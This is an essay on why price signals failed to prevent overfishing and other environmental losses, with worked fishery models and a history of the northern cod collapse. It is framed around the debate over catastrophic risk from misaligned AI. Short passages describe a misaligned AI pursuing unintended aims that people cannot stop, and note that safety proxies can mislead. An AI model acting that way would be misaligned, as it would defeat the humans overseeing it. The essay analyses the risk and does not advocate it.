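# Resource and environmental failures that price signals did not correct, and what they imply for risks from misaligned AI

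## What a price signal needs in order to correct scarcity

A price signal is a change in price that shows buyers and sellers that something has become scarcer or more plentiful and gives them a reason to respond. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who know nothing about mining use less of it. Many twentieth-century writers forecast that the world would soon run short of metals, fuels and food. Most of those shortages did not come or did not last, and economists usually explain this by saying that prices rose and people adjusted.

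Price signals have not protected everything that people take from nature. Fishing fleets emptied some of the world's richest fishing grounds, hunters wiped out whole species, and farmers have pumped groundwater faster than rain replaces it. Manufacturers sold cheap gases that thinned the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In some of these cases no price changed, while in others the price rose and made it profitable to go after what was left.

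The contrast matters for AI because one argument against forecasts of an AI catastrophe compares them to the failed forecasts of scarcity. Whether that comparison is fair depends on why the scarcity forecasts failed.

### Copper, from shortage to substitute

Copper is a good metal to follow because its price has recently hit record highs. It first passed $12,000 a tonne in December 2025 and briefly passed $14,500 in January 2026, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Copper prices have hit record highs, but smelters face mounting strategic pressures* (2026). It peaked again in August, as the trade journalist Marc Szombathy reported in *Die Kupferpreise erreichten im August-Verlauf Höchstwerte* (2026).

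A high copper price makes it worthwhile to mine ore that was too poor to dig at the old price, and gives companies more reason to pay for exploration. Manufacturers look for ways to use thinner wire. Scrap becomes worth collecting, and some smelters that now earn almost nothing for processing mined concentrate have moved towards recycling, where they benefit from the high copper price. Lower prices have the opposite effect. *Trade Barriers for Copper Scrap and their Effects*, a study by Klöppelt, Naundorf and colleagues for a metal-recycling association, warns that export restrictions would push scrap prices down and weaken the incentive to collect scrap.

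High prices can also lead buyers to switch to substitutes. Reuters' *Factbox-Why companies are swapping copper for aluminium* (2026) describes copper's record price as another reason to choose aluminium, which is cheaper and lighter. Huang (2026), in *Aluminum gains ground as high copper prices push substitution across industries*, found the switch spreading through the car, power and appliance industries. Some substitutes are not metals. Menke, in *Cornucopians and Convervation*, gives the example of telephone wire, which glass fibre and radio waves have mostly replaced.

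The economist Julian Simon built a general theory on this chain. He is best known for betting the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would not become more expensive over a decade (retold by Our World in Data). In his summary of the theory in *Resources and Population* (1996), more people and higher incomes raise demand, which raises prices. Higher prices prompt a search for new supplies and substitutes. Most of the searchers fail, but a few succeed, and Simon argues that their discoveries leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened.

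In *The Ultimate Resource* (1996 edition), Simon argued that prices not only recover after a shortage but end up lower than before it, because people keep the knowledge they gain while looking for solutions. He also thought that counting tonnes in the ground was the wrong way to measure a resource, because people want the service that copper performs, such as carrying current, and can invent other ways to supply it. By his figures, the amount of copper an hour's work could buy in the United States had been rising since 1800.

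The present copper market only partly fits this account. According to the IEA, the average grade of ore in copper mines has fallen 40% since 1991, and only 5% of the deposits found in the last 35 years were found in the last decade. The agency expects supply from current and planned projects to fall 30% short of demand by 2035. Simon would have distrusted this method. In "The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity", the opening chapter of his book, he contrasted the engineer, who subtracts expected use from known stocks, with the economist, who extends the long trend in costs. The IEA's projection is based on today's projects, and a high price gives people a reason to close the gap. The IEA itself recommends new mines, more efficient use, substitution and recycling, but it would be rash to assume that these will close the gap cheaply.

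### The five conditions

The chain from shortage to substitute depends on five facts about copper that are easy to overlook because they are ordinary. Each can fail separately.

1. Somebody owns the resource and can exclude others from it.
2. The price carries the full cost of taking and using the resource, including the cost to bystanders.
3. The price tracks the true state of the resource.
4. Responses arrive before serious damage does.
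5. People can undo their mistakes.

Ownership comes first because it makes saving a resource for later worthwhile. A mining company that leaves ore in the ground this year can sell it next year if the price is better, but a fishing crew that leaves a fish in the open sea has probably left it to another crew. Simon's account relies on ownership more than he acknowledges. He argued that today's price already reflects tomorrow's scarcity, since speculators who foresee a shortage buy early and hoard. But speculators can only hoard what they can keep others from taking, so nobody holds wild cod in the sea to sell at a higher price later.

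The second condition is that the price must include harm to third parties. The price of copper can reflect copper's scarcity very well and still leave out the harm to people who breathe the smelter's smoke. Simon recognized this in the chapter *The Peculiar Theory of Pollution*, where he observed that private firms supply most natural resources for profit, whereas clean air comes largely from public agencies, through rules and fines that are "far less automatic". He still expected richer societies to demand cleaner air and get it, but that is a prediction about politics, so metal prices are not evidence for it.

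Even for copper, the third condition holds only roughly. The IEA attributes part of the 2026 peak to mine disruptions, stockpiling in the United States ahead of possible tariffs, and financial speculation, none of which has much to do with how much copper the earth contains. Simon gave a similar warning about oil in 1973, when a cartel raised the price although production costs had not risen. These errors exaggerate scarcity, so at worst they make people economise too early. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a price that stays low while the resource runs down gives people no reason to use less of it.

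Copper mining responds slowly to high prices. A new mine takes around 17 years to go from discovery to production, according to the IEA. Szombathy reports in *Kupfer* (2026) that world mine output was 0.9% lower in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, despite high prices, while refined output rose by 1.7%. But the other responses are faster, and the delay does limited harm. Buyers pay more for cable or put off a project, and the ore is still there when the mine opens.

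Copper also comes close to meeting the fifth condition, that mistakes can be reversed. Manufacturers who switch to aluminium and regret it can switch back, and the copper in old buildings can still be reused. An extinct species can't be brought back at any price, and some damaged systems stay damaged after the pressure on them has gone, which scientists call hysteresis. When a mistake may be permanent, keeping a choice open until more is known has a value of its own, called option value, which ordinary market prices often leave out.

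### Externalities and the bargain that can remove them

The cost missing from the price under the second condition is an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than those who decide on it, and so stays out of the price. The English economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic analysis in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). *Anatomy of Market Failure I*, from the newsletter Knowledge Problem, explains that the word itself came later. Pigou described a person A who sells a service to B and, in doing so, helps or harms third parties. A cannot charge those he helps or be made to compensate those he harms.

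Pigou's best-known example is factory smoke, which damages buildings, dirties washing and forces people to burn lamps in the daytime. The factory owner produces too much because he compares revenue only with his own costs, and other people bear the rest. The same reasoning applies to benefits. Researchers receive only a small part of what their work eventually gives everyone else, so people left to themselves will do too little research. Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that harm others and subsidise those that benefit them.

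Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that economists had accepted this remedy too quickly. His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Two steers destroy three tons of crop a year, and three steers destroy six tons. The crop is worth $1 a ton, so the third steer costs the farmer $3 a year.

Suppose the third steer would earn the cattle-raiser $2 and destroy $3 of the farmer's crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he will not keep the steer. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of the animal, the cattle-raiser will accept anything over $2, and the steer will still go. If the steer would earn $4, it stays under either rule. The law determines who pays whom but does not change the size of the herd, provided that both men know their rights and can bargain at no cost. Coase added that either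 choice harms someone, because protecting the crops means giving up some meat, and that the sensible aim is to avoid the more serious loss.

The proviso matters a great deal, and Coase spent the next part of the article on it. People who want to bargain must find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Two neighbours can manage that. A factory whose smoke drifts over a city would have to deal with a vast number of people, and bargaining with them might cost more than it could save. Coase allowed that government regulation may do better in such cases. He did not think it always would, because regulation has its own costs and errors, and sometimes putting up with the harm costs least.

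An externality does not by itself prove that the damage will continue. When rights are clear and bargaining costs little, a deal can make someone bear the missing cost. The worrying cases have too many parties, or victims who cannot take part because nobody yet knows who they will be.

### Open access, common property and public goods

Ownership can be missing in more than one way, and the vocabulary is confusing.

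A resource is open access when nobody can exclude others from taking it. The standard example is an unregulated ocean fishery, where a fish belongs to no one until someone catches it, so every crew has a reason to get there first. Jonathan Karpoff, in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (2021), argues that this lack of exclusive rights is the source of the problem that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. Hardin blamed individual freedom and population growth in a finite world. Karpoff replies that two fishermen are enough to start a wasteful race, and that heavy demand need not cause one if somebody has the right to exclude others.

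Common property, by contrast, belongs to a defined group that can exclude outsiders and set rules for its members. Medieval villagers often ran their pastures this way, and custom determined who could graze animals there. Hardin's imaginary pasture was "open to all", so it was not common property in this sense. Older writers used the phrase more loosely. *Environmental Pollution and the Economy*, from the magazine *Resources*, uses "common property" for the air and other assets that are hard to own privately, most of which now count as open access.

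A public good, such as a radio signal, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using. It is also hard to keep people out of an open fishery, but each fish caught leaves fewer for others. People therefore take too much from an open-access resource, whereas they pay too little towards a public good because they can enjoy it without paying.

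Open access, externalities and public goods can all be involved in the same situation. The air over an industrial city is open access for anyone with a chimney, the smoke is an externality for the residents, and a clean-up would be a public good.

These arrangements can change. Karpoff draws on the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued in 1967 that communities create exclusive rights once the losses from doing without them exceed the cost of defining and enforcing them. This is the best reason for optimism about a resource that nobody owns yet, because people have more incentive to organise as the resource becomes more valuable. But they still have to organise in time, so Demsetz's argument depends on the fourth condition.

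### The argument from failed forecasts

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. In the catastrophe at issue, a very capable misaligned system acts on those aims, and people cannot stop it or repair the damage.

The case for doubting such forecasts can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past forecasts of scarcity failed.
2. They failed because rising prices led people to correct the shortage.
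3. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe resemble those forecasts.
4. So forecasts of an AI catastrophe deserve a low starting probability.

The conclusion is about a base rate, which is the share of comparable cases in which an outcome occurred. The base rate serves as a starting estimate for a new case, and direct evidence about AI could still change that estimate.

For minerals, considerable evidence supports the first premise. Simon's favourite illustration was a 1976 forecast by the scientist Earl Cook, who predicted that mercury prices would keep rising because they had risen recently and the supply was finite. The price began falling again almost immediately. Simon also claimed that alarms which contradict a long trend turn out wrong far more often than the trend does. We cannot infer from mercury whether the same is true of fisheries or the ozone layer.

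The third premise is the main difficulty. If the second premise is right, the scarcity forecasts failed because of a particular mechanism that needed its five conditions, not because of the features they share with forecasts of AI catastrophe. Those shared features are a warning of disaster and a call for costly action before the disaster is visible. A resemblance between the two kinds of forecast justifies carrying over the low base rate only if it includes the five conditions or something with the same effect. This fits Simon's own rule for forecasting, that a past trend supports a prediction only if the conditions that produced it can be expected to continue.

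A defender of the argument could give up the second premise and keep the conclusion. Simon also thought that society produces too many alarms. He wrote that frightening forecasts get more attention than soothing ones, and that organisations formed to fight a danger do not always disband when it passes. If that is the main reason the old forecasts failed, warnings about AI could fail for the same reason, whether or not a price is involved. Warnings about unpriced harms should then have failed about as often as warnings about metals, which can be tested against the historical record.

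A missing condition would remove one reason to expect a forecast of catastrophe to fail, but it would not show that the forecast is true. Law, politics or professional caution might still correct the problem, as the price corrected copper scarcity. The starting estimate would then have to come from harms that no working price corrected.

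## Open access: why fishing continues when nobody owns the fish

In the summer of 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed Prince Edward Island's fishing industry for a local development committee. The numbers of lobster traps and fishermen had grown substantially, but landings had not risen in years, and the fishermen earned little. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces how Gordon developed a theory from this fieldwork.

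Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation at sea occurs because fishing grounds yield no resource rent (earnings beyond the full cost of harvesting). The owner of a rich fishing ground would collect that rent, but where anyone may fish, newcomers keep arriving until no rent is left.

### The Gordon-Schaefer model

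Economists now teach this argument as the Gordon-Schaefer model. Gordon's version was static and had no equation for how a fish population grows over time. The biologist Milner Schaefer objected to this omission and added one in 1957.

The model begins with the fish. Call the stock S and the largest stock the sea can support K. A small stock adds little weight each year because few fish are breeding, and a stock near K adds little because food and space run short. Logistic growth describes both:

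growth per year = r × S × (1 − S/K)

Here r is the growth rate of a small stock. Suppose r is 0.5 and K is 1 million tonnes. The stock then grows fastest at 500,000 tonnes, when it adds 125,000 tonnes a year. That is the maximum sustainable yield, the most that fishermen can take year after year.

The catch depends on how many boats are fishing and how many fish there are to find:

catch per year = q × E × S

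E is fishing effort, measured in boats working a full year, and q is the share of the stock that one boat catches in a year. If q is one thousandth, a boat lands 1,000 tonnes from an untouched stock of 1 million tonnes, but 200 tonnes from a stock of 200,000 tonnes.

Finally, suppose that fish sell for $1,000 a tonne and that a boat costs $200,000 a year to run, including normal wages and a normal return on the money invested in it. The first boats to arrive each land fish worth $1 million and clear $800,000. Other people notice. In the version of the model in the University of Oslo's *Rent dissipation and Regulation* (2013), boats enter at a rate proportional to the profit on offer, and the stock shrinks as they come. Entry stops when a boat's catch just pays for the boat. If w is the yearly cost of a boat and p the price of fish, that happens when p × q × S = w, so

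open-access stock = w / (p × q)

With these numbers the stock settles at 200 thousand tonnes. At that size it would grow by 80 thousand tonnes a year, but 400 boats catch all of that growth. Each boat lands 200 tonnes worth $200,000, which exactly covers its costs, so the rent is zero.

The formula for the open-access stock does not include the growth rate r, so fishermen drive a slow-growing species down to the same level as a fast-growing one if the two are equally valuable and equally easy to catch. Slow growth only reduces the number of boats that can make a living at that level.

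In this model, a single owner who can keep everyone else out and values later profits as much as earlier ones makes the most money by keeping the stock at 600 thousand tonnes, halfway between the open-access stock and K. The owner catches 120 thousand tonnes a year with 200 boats, takes in $120 million, spends $40 million and keeps $80 million. That is 50% more fish than under open access, with half as many boats, because each boat has three times as many fish to find. An owner who discounts the future, counting later profits for less than earlier ones, keeps a smaller stock. The mathematician Colin Clark later showed that this could be a serious problem for slow-growing animals.

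The 400 crews in the open fishery are acting sensibly given their incentives. Suppose they cut the fleet to 200 boats and let the stock recover. An outsider who joins as the 201st boat will land about 598 tonnes a year and make a profit of nearly $400,000. Total landings will rise by only 198 tonnes, because the existing boats would have caught the other 400. The newcomer earns income from all 598 tonnes, while the other fishermen bear almost all of the loss, which is an externality in the sense of the last section. The owner of a 202nd boat has nearly the same incentive to join, and others keep joining until the fleet is back at 400.

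### Why a higher price makes things worse

If the price of fish doubles to $2,000 a tonne, the open-access stock halves to 100 thousand tonnes, and the yearly catch drops from 80 thousand tonnes to 45 thousand. A sole owner facing the same price reduces the stock only from 600 thousand tonnes to 550 thousand and catches about 124 thousand tonnes a year, slightly more than before. The table gives stocks and catches, in thousands of tonnes, at other prices.

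| Price per tonne | Open-access stock | Open-access catch | Owner's stock | Owner's catch | Owner's yearly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 800 | 80 | 900 | 45 | $1 million |
| $400 | 500 | 125 | 750 | 94 | $13 million |
| $1,000 | 200 | 80 | 600 | 120 | $80 million |
| $2,000 | 100 | 45 | 550 | 124 | $203 million |
| $4,000 | 50 | 24 | 525 | 125 | $451 million |

An ordinary supply curve slopes upwards because producers offer more when the price is higher, and the owner's curve does too. The open-access catch rises with the price up to $400 and then falls, so its curve bends backwards. The economist Parzival Copes named this curve in *The Backward-Bending Supply Curve of the Fishing Industry* (1970), which builds on Gordon's article.

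The curve shows only where the fishery ends up, and the early response to a higher price can be misleading. Just after the price doubles, the stock is still 200 and each boat makes a profit of $200,000 a year. More boats arrive and landings rise, just as copper production would rise if its price doubled. Landings fall later, when the stock has shrunk. If buyers then bid more for the smaller catch, the price rises again and makes still more fishing profitable.

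Better sonar or stronger engines raise q, and doubling q lowers the stock as much as doubling the price does. In Julian Simon's account of copper, high prices lead people to find cheaper ways of getting the metal, which eventually leaves everyone better off. But in an open fishery past the bend in the curve, cheaper ways of catching fish leave everyone with fewer fish.

Cheap fish need little protection. At $250 a tonne, the open fishery keeps four-fifths of its natural stock, and an owner would earn only about $1 million a year from it. Open access can therefore look harmless for a long time and become destructive only when demand grows or boats improve.

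None of these figures describes a real fishery. The Oslo notes call the assumptions of such models "heroic", and Gordon admitted in a 1954 letter that his equations looked impractical for managing fisheries, though he hoped statistics would fix that. Real crews differ in skill and costs, so the better ones keep some profit and the rent does not vanish entirely. A more worrying assumption is that fish become harder to catch as they become rarer, which is why the decline stops at 200 in the example. The notes point out that open access wipes out the stock if the cost of catching a fish stays the same however few are left.

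### Hardin's ruin and Gordon's waste

Garrett Hardin published his essay on the tragedy of the commons fourteen years after Gordon's article. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) observe that he mentioned neither Gordon nor the economist Anthony Scott, who extended Gordon's theory in 1955. Gordon's and Hardin's accounts are easy to confuse, but they lead to different expectations.

Hardin's herdsmen add cattle until the pasture is ruined, while Gordon's fishermen stop adding boats when the average boat only breaks even. By then the rent is gone, whether or not the stock is badly depleted. Karpoff, comparing the two, notes that society can suffer this loss without the resource being physically ruined. In the example, the loss is $80 million a year. Half is spent on 200 boats that a well-run fishery would not need, and half is the value of the extra 40 thousand tonnes of fish that a larger stock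 would yield.

Hardin and Scott also disagree about the solution. Hardin briefly allowed that private property could avert the tragedy, but most of his essay argues for coercion, above all to limit births. Scott proposed a sole owner with the right to exclude others. Without that right, he argued, a conscientious fisherman who holds back achieves nothing. Two American biologists had already made this point about Alaskan salmon in 1919. In a report quoted by Karpoff, they wrote that whatever one canner spares for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans."

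The United States came close to testing the two views when it claimed a 200-mile fishing zone in 1976. Supporters expected stocks to recover once the foreign fleets had gone, which makes sense if the problem is too much fishing pressure. In the Gordon-Schaefer model, however, the open-access stock depends on costs and prices, not the fishers' nationality, so American boats should have replaced the foreign ones. Karpoff reports that overfishing continued because most fisheries were still open to any American who wanted to fish, and that this puzzled policymakers. Canada's northern cod later collapsed largely inside a similar zone.

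### Groups that make their own rules

A resource can belong to a group as well as to a sole owner. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop complained in 1975 that economists had taken "common property" to mean unrestricted access, even though communities had managed resources through common-property institutions since before recorded economic history.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many of the cases that support this argument in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990). One is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishermen used to fight over the best spots. In the 1970s their cooperative listed fishing sites spaced far enough apart that nets would not interfere. Each September the fishermen draw lots for a starting site, and every day each boat moves to the next one, so everyone gets a turn at the good sites. Enforcement takes almost no effort, because the crew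 assigned to a site will be there to object if another boat tries to use it. Another case is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter.

In the lasting arrangements Ostrom found, it was clear who belonged to the group, the users had a say in the rules, and they watched each other and punished first offences lightly. She also described failures, including the Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where large, mixed fleets never agreed on limits. *Private and Common Property Rights* (Ostrom 2000) later discussed which attributes of a resource favour communal ownership. Feeny and colleagues reviewed two decades of evidence and similarly concluded that private, communal and state ownership can all work.

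Case studies like these show that people who share a resource don't always ruin it. But we can't infer from them how often groups succeed, because researchers tend to study arrangements that lasted. Alanya's rules also assign fishing spots rather than shares of the catch, so they are better evidence that a group can end wasteful competition for spots than that it can protect a fish stock. And rules that work for a hundred neighbours in one harbour may not work for fleets that cross oceans and never meet.

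### Testing the ownership remedy

Governments have mostly started by setting a total allowable catch, the legal limit on the weight of fish taken from a stock in a season, and closing the fishery when the fleet reaches it.

An enforced catch limit can protect the fish, but it does not remove the reason to race for them. Suppose a regulator in the example limits the catch to 120 thousand tonnes and holds the stock at 600 thousand. A boat can now catch 600 tonnes in a full year and needs only 200 to break even. If a boat costs $200,000 a year however long it fishes, boats will keep entering until there are 600 of them, each fishing at full capacity for about four months and then sitting idle. That is more boats than the unregulated fishery had, and the rent is still zero. The Oslo notes cite work by Frances Homans and James Wilen showing that such "regulated open access" may in some cases be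 worse than no regulation. Regulated open access also gives fishermen a motive to lobby for a higher limit. A fixed limit is also risky when the stock falls below the level the regulator assumed.

Catch shares are meant to end the race by dividing the ceiling on the catch among fishermen, communities or cooperatives in advance. The economist Francis Christy suggested the idea in the 1970s. The usual form is the individual transferable quota, which holders can sell or lease. With the stock at 600, a tonne costs about $333 to catch and sells for $1,000, so the right to land it would lease for about $667. This gives fish in the sea a price, which they did not have before. A Pigouvian tax of $667 per tonne landed would have the same effect on the stock. Either way, the regulator must know the size of the stock and the fleet's costs, a requirement the Oslo notes call "formidable".

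*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) is the best-known test of whether catch shares protect fish. The researchers used catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, of which 121 had adopted transferable quotas, a form of catch share, by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By this measure, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and the collapse rate among fisheries with quotas was about half the rate among the rest.

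Quotas were concentrated in places such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, which may have had healthier fisheries to begin with, so a simple comparison could overstate the benefit of quotas. To address this, Costello and colleagues matched quota fisheries with similar ones elsewhere, by ecosystem, genus or species. The quota fisheries were still about 7 percentage points less likely to have collapsed. Each further year under quotas lowered the risk by roughly another half a percentage point, enough to cancel the yearly rise in collapses among other fisheries. The benefit appeared larger when they compared each fishery with its own past. They estimated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9% would have been collapsed in 2003.

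I would put less weight on that last figure than on the direction of the result.

The study by Costello and colleagues extrapolates from about 1% of fisheries to all of them. Comparing a fishery with its own past accounts for lasting differences, such as a productive ecosystem, but not for other changes made when quotas are introduced. A government that hands out shares must also count the fish, set a ceiling on the catch and police landings, and many of the comparison fisheries may have had none of that. The study is therefore better evidence for ownership combined with an enforced ceiling than for ownership alone. Its measure of collapse is also crude, because a low catch can mean that a regulator is letting the stock rebuild. Costello and colleagues acknowledged this, but expected the error to hide some of the benefit of quotas, and stricter definitions of collapse did not weaken their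 result.

A later study, *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017), tested whether catch shares lengthen fishing seasons. It paired each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not, and compared the length of their seasons before and after the change. On average, catch shares made seasons longer. This design deals with selection more directly, but season length is evidence about waste and safety at sea, and only weak evidence about the size of the stock. *Slowing the race to fish*, the researchers' commentary on the study, describes a few fisheries where the season became shorter. These tended to involve cheaper species caught alongside more valuable ones, perhaps because crews caught the cheaper fish quickly to leave time for the rest.

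Even if catch shares work, they can hurt people who don't receive them. In the worked example, moving from open access to the owner's plan retires 200 of the 400 boats and creates $80 million a year for whoever holds the rights. Crews without quota may lose their living, and harbours may suffer if local boat owners sell out to larger companies. Birkenbach and colleagues call these concerns legitimate and concede that some of the cost savings from catch shares reflect consolidation, which may not benefit the wider fishing community. TerraDaily's *New Study Offers Solution To Global Fisheries Collapse* (2008) mentions limits on how much quota one holder may own and community-owned quotas as partial answers. The gain is large enough in principle to compensate the losers, but nothing in the model ensures that they are compensated.

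### The world's fish stocks in 2026

In its latest two-yearly report, published in June 2026, the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) classes 62.4% of assessed stocks worldwide as sustainably fished and 37.6% as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The sustainable share was 64.5% two years earlier. The FAO now assesses 2,665 stocks separately, up from about 500, and Wyke (2026), in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*, attributes part of the fall to new methods and newly included stocks. The sustainable share has also declined over the longer term.

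The total wild catch has changed much less. It was about 92 million tonnes in 2024 and has stayed between 86 and 94 million since the late 1980s, according to FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026). Growth in supply has come from fish farming, which passed 100 million tonnes of aquatic animals for the first time. Farmed fish are the kind of substitute Simon would have expected, and they have kept seafood plentiful. But they have not relieved pressure on wild stocks the way aluminium can relieve pressure on copper, partly because farmed salmon and shrimp often eat feed made from wild fish.

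The averages combine regions that differ widely. MSC (2026), an organisation that certifies fisheries, lists the share of stocks fished sustainably as 100% in Antarctic waters and 89.3% in the Northeast Pacific, but 47.1% in the Eastern Central Atlantic and 45.7% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Sustainably fished stocks also supply 72.6% of assessed landings by weight, which means that big stocks are generally in better condition than small ones.

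Manuel Barange, who directs the FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that insufficient management is a bigger problem than illegal fishing. He said tuna are valuable enough to attract money for counting and controlling the catch, but doing the same for a cheap fish such as Senegalese sardinella would be financially crippling. Harold Demsetz's theory of property rights predicts roughly this pattern, because it holds that people create rules of exclusion when the gains exceed the cost. A high price can therefore help save a fish if some of the revenue funds management before too much of it has gone into boats. Sardinella may never attract enough money for management, even though many people depend on it.

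## Misread scarcity: the collapse and partial recovery of northern cod

Northern cod collapsed even though the stock was valuable enough to pay for research ships, patrols and catch limits. It lives off southern Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a briefing for the Canadian parliament, put the yearly catch in the century before 1950 at about 250,000 tonnes, which the stock withstood without obvious decline.

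European factory trawlers arrived in the 1950s and 1960s. They could fish in any weather, use sonar to find cod gathered to spawn, and freeze the catch on board. The catch reached 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to about 139,000 tonnes by 1978. Canada could not keep these boats away, and the website Sustainable Fisheries UW describes the fishery of those years as practically open access. Gordon's theory accounts well for that decline but less well for the collapse of the early 1990s, because by then Canada controlled the fishery.

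### A regulated fishery

Northern cod had a total allowable catch from 1973, but at first the limit was too high to hold back any fleet. On 1 January 1977 Canada claimed control of fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The federal fisheries department, Fisheries and Oceans Canada, then managed the whole stock and decided which Canadian boats could fish it. From 1984 it aimed to let them take about 16% of the fishable stock each year.

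The fishery was no longer open access. On average, only 3% to 5% of the stock was outside the Canadian zone, and Emery reports that Canadian boats never caught more than the total allowable catch. Foreign boats fishing just outside the zone pushed the total catch over the limit in 1989, but for most of the decade the fleets stayed within or close to it. The table gives Emery's figures for selected years, in thousands of tonnes. Inshore boats were mostly small and used traps, lines and fixed nets, while the offshore fleet used trawlers.

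| Year | Inshore catch | Offshore catch | Total catch | Total allowable catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 81 | 57 | 138 | 135 |
| 1982 | 113 | 117 | 230 | 230 |
| 1984 | 98 | 135 | 232 | 266 |
| 1986 | 72 | 179 | 251 | 266 |
| 1988 | 101 | 168 | 269 | 266 |
| 1989 | 103 | 151 | 253 | 235 |
| 1990 | 113 | 106 | 219 | 199 |
| 1991 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 190 |

The catch limit nearly doubled between 1978 and 1984, and many people expected it to keep rising. In 1982 a federal task force projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Companies borrowed heavily to buy boats and build processing plants. The limit, the projection and the borrowing all depended on the department's estimate of how many cod there were, which was far too high.

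### How catch rates hid the decline

Nobody can count the cod in the sea, so scientists estimate the stock from research surveys and from what the boats bring in. One common measure is catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes per day of trawling. In the Gordon-Schaefer model the catch equals q × E × S, and dividing by effort gives

catch per unit of effort = q × S

Here S is the stock and q is the share of it that one unit of effort catches. If q stays constant, halving the stock halves the catch rate, so the catch rate is a good measure of the stock. But q can rise as the stock shrinks.

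Suppose a million tonnes of cod are spread evenly over 100 fishing grounds, and a trawler on any of them catches 10 tonnes a day. The stock then falls to 250,000 tonnes, and the remaining fish gather on 25 of the grounds, as densely as before. A skipper who knows where they are still catches 10 tonnes a day, because q, the share of the stock caught in a day's trawling, has quadrupled. A research ship that trawled on grounds chosen at random would find most of them empty, and its average catch would drop to 2.5 tonnes a day.

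Fisheries scientists call it hyperstability when an indicator stays high while the stock it is meant to measure falls. The same danger exists wherever people rely on a convenient proxy for something they can't observe directly, as they may have to when judging the safety of AI systems.

Two features of the cod fishery made it likely that catch rates would overstate the number of fish left. Offshore trawlers worked the dense schools that gathered to spawn, so their catches came from places where cod were still plentiful. Their equipment was also improving, so a day's fishing in 1988 could take more fish from the same stock than a day's fishing in 1978. A review panel under the historian Leslie Harris warned in 1990 that heavy investment in boats was hiding the true death rate from fishing, because scientists underestimated the effort behind each tonne landed.

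Overestimating a stock leads to an excessive catch limit. A limit of 266,000 tonnes is 16% of a stock of about 1.66 million tonnes. If the true stock is half that size, boats can legally take 32% of it. Northern cod were overfished in roughly this way. According to Brubaker (2000), in *Unnatural Disaster*, the government's scientific advisers concluded at the end of 1988 that fishermen had been taking cod at about twice the sustainable rate for much of the decade.

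*The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium* (Schrank and Roy, 2013) traces how scientists came to understand the mistake. In 1987, a review led by Lee Alverson found that the department was underestimating fishing mortality and so overestimating the stock. In 1996, the fisheries scientists Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire accepted that the overestimates went back to 1977. Among the causes, they emphasised the assumption that catch per unit of effort is strictly proportional to stock size. They also found that even Alverson's highest estimate of fishing mortality had been too low.

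Inshore fishermen had noticed trouble earlier. They set traps and nets near the coast and depended on cod swimming in to feed each summer, so they could not follow the last dense schools out to sea. Between 1982 and 1986 their catch fell from 113,000 to 72,000 tonnes, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. The inshore fishermen blamed the trawlers, and in 1986 their association hired three biologists, who concluded that the department had been overestimating the stock by as much as 55% a year.

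The department dismissed that review as superficial, which Brubaker says was partly for administrative reasons. About fifty trawlers owned by a few companies supplied uniform figures, while tens of thousands of inshore fishermen used different gear in different places and often offered anecdotes.

The inshore catch was not a consistently reliable indicator. It recovered after 1986 and by 1990 was back at its 1982 level of 113,000 tonnes, but a year later it had fallen by almost half. An official who trusted only the inshore figures would have been worried in 1986 but no longer worried in 1990, just before the collapse.

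### What cod prices did

Maine cod prices are a rough guide to prices in the period. According to state figures, fishermen there received 31 US cents a pound in 1981, 33 cents in 1984, 70 cents in 1987 and 50 cents in 1988.

The jump to 70 cents came at the wrong time to be a warning of scarcity. The price fell by more than a quarter in 1988, when the advisers found out how badly they had misjudged northern cod. The low prices at the start of the decade are also hard to explain by the state of the stock. Canada's Atlantic fishing industry was in financial trouble in 1981 partly because American demand was weak and Iceland and Norway were selling more fish, while northern cod was recovering.

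Prices had little chance of tracking the stock, because buyers pay for landed fish and cannot see how many are left in the water. Boats landed between 219,000 and 269,000 tonnes of northern cod every year from 1982 to 1990, so buyers saw no sign of scarcity. A mining company has to report higher costs as it runs down its best ore, but the cost of catching cod did not rise much until very late because catch rates were hyperstable, meaning they fell more slowly than the stock.

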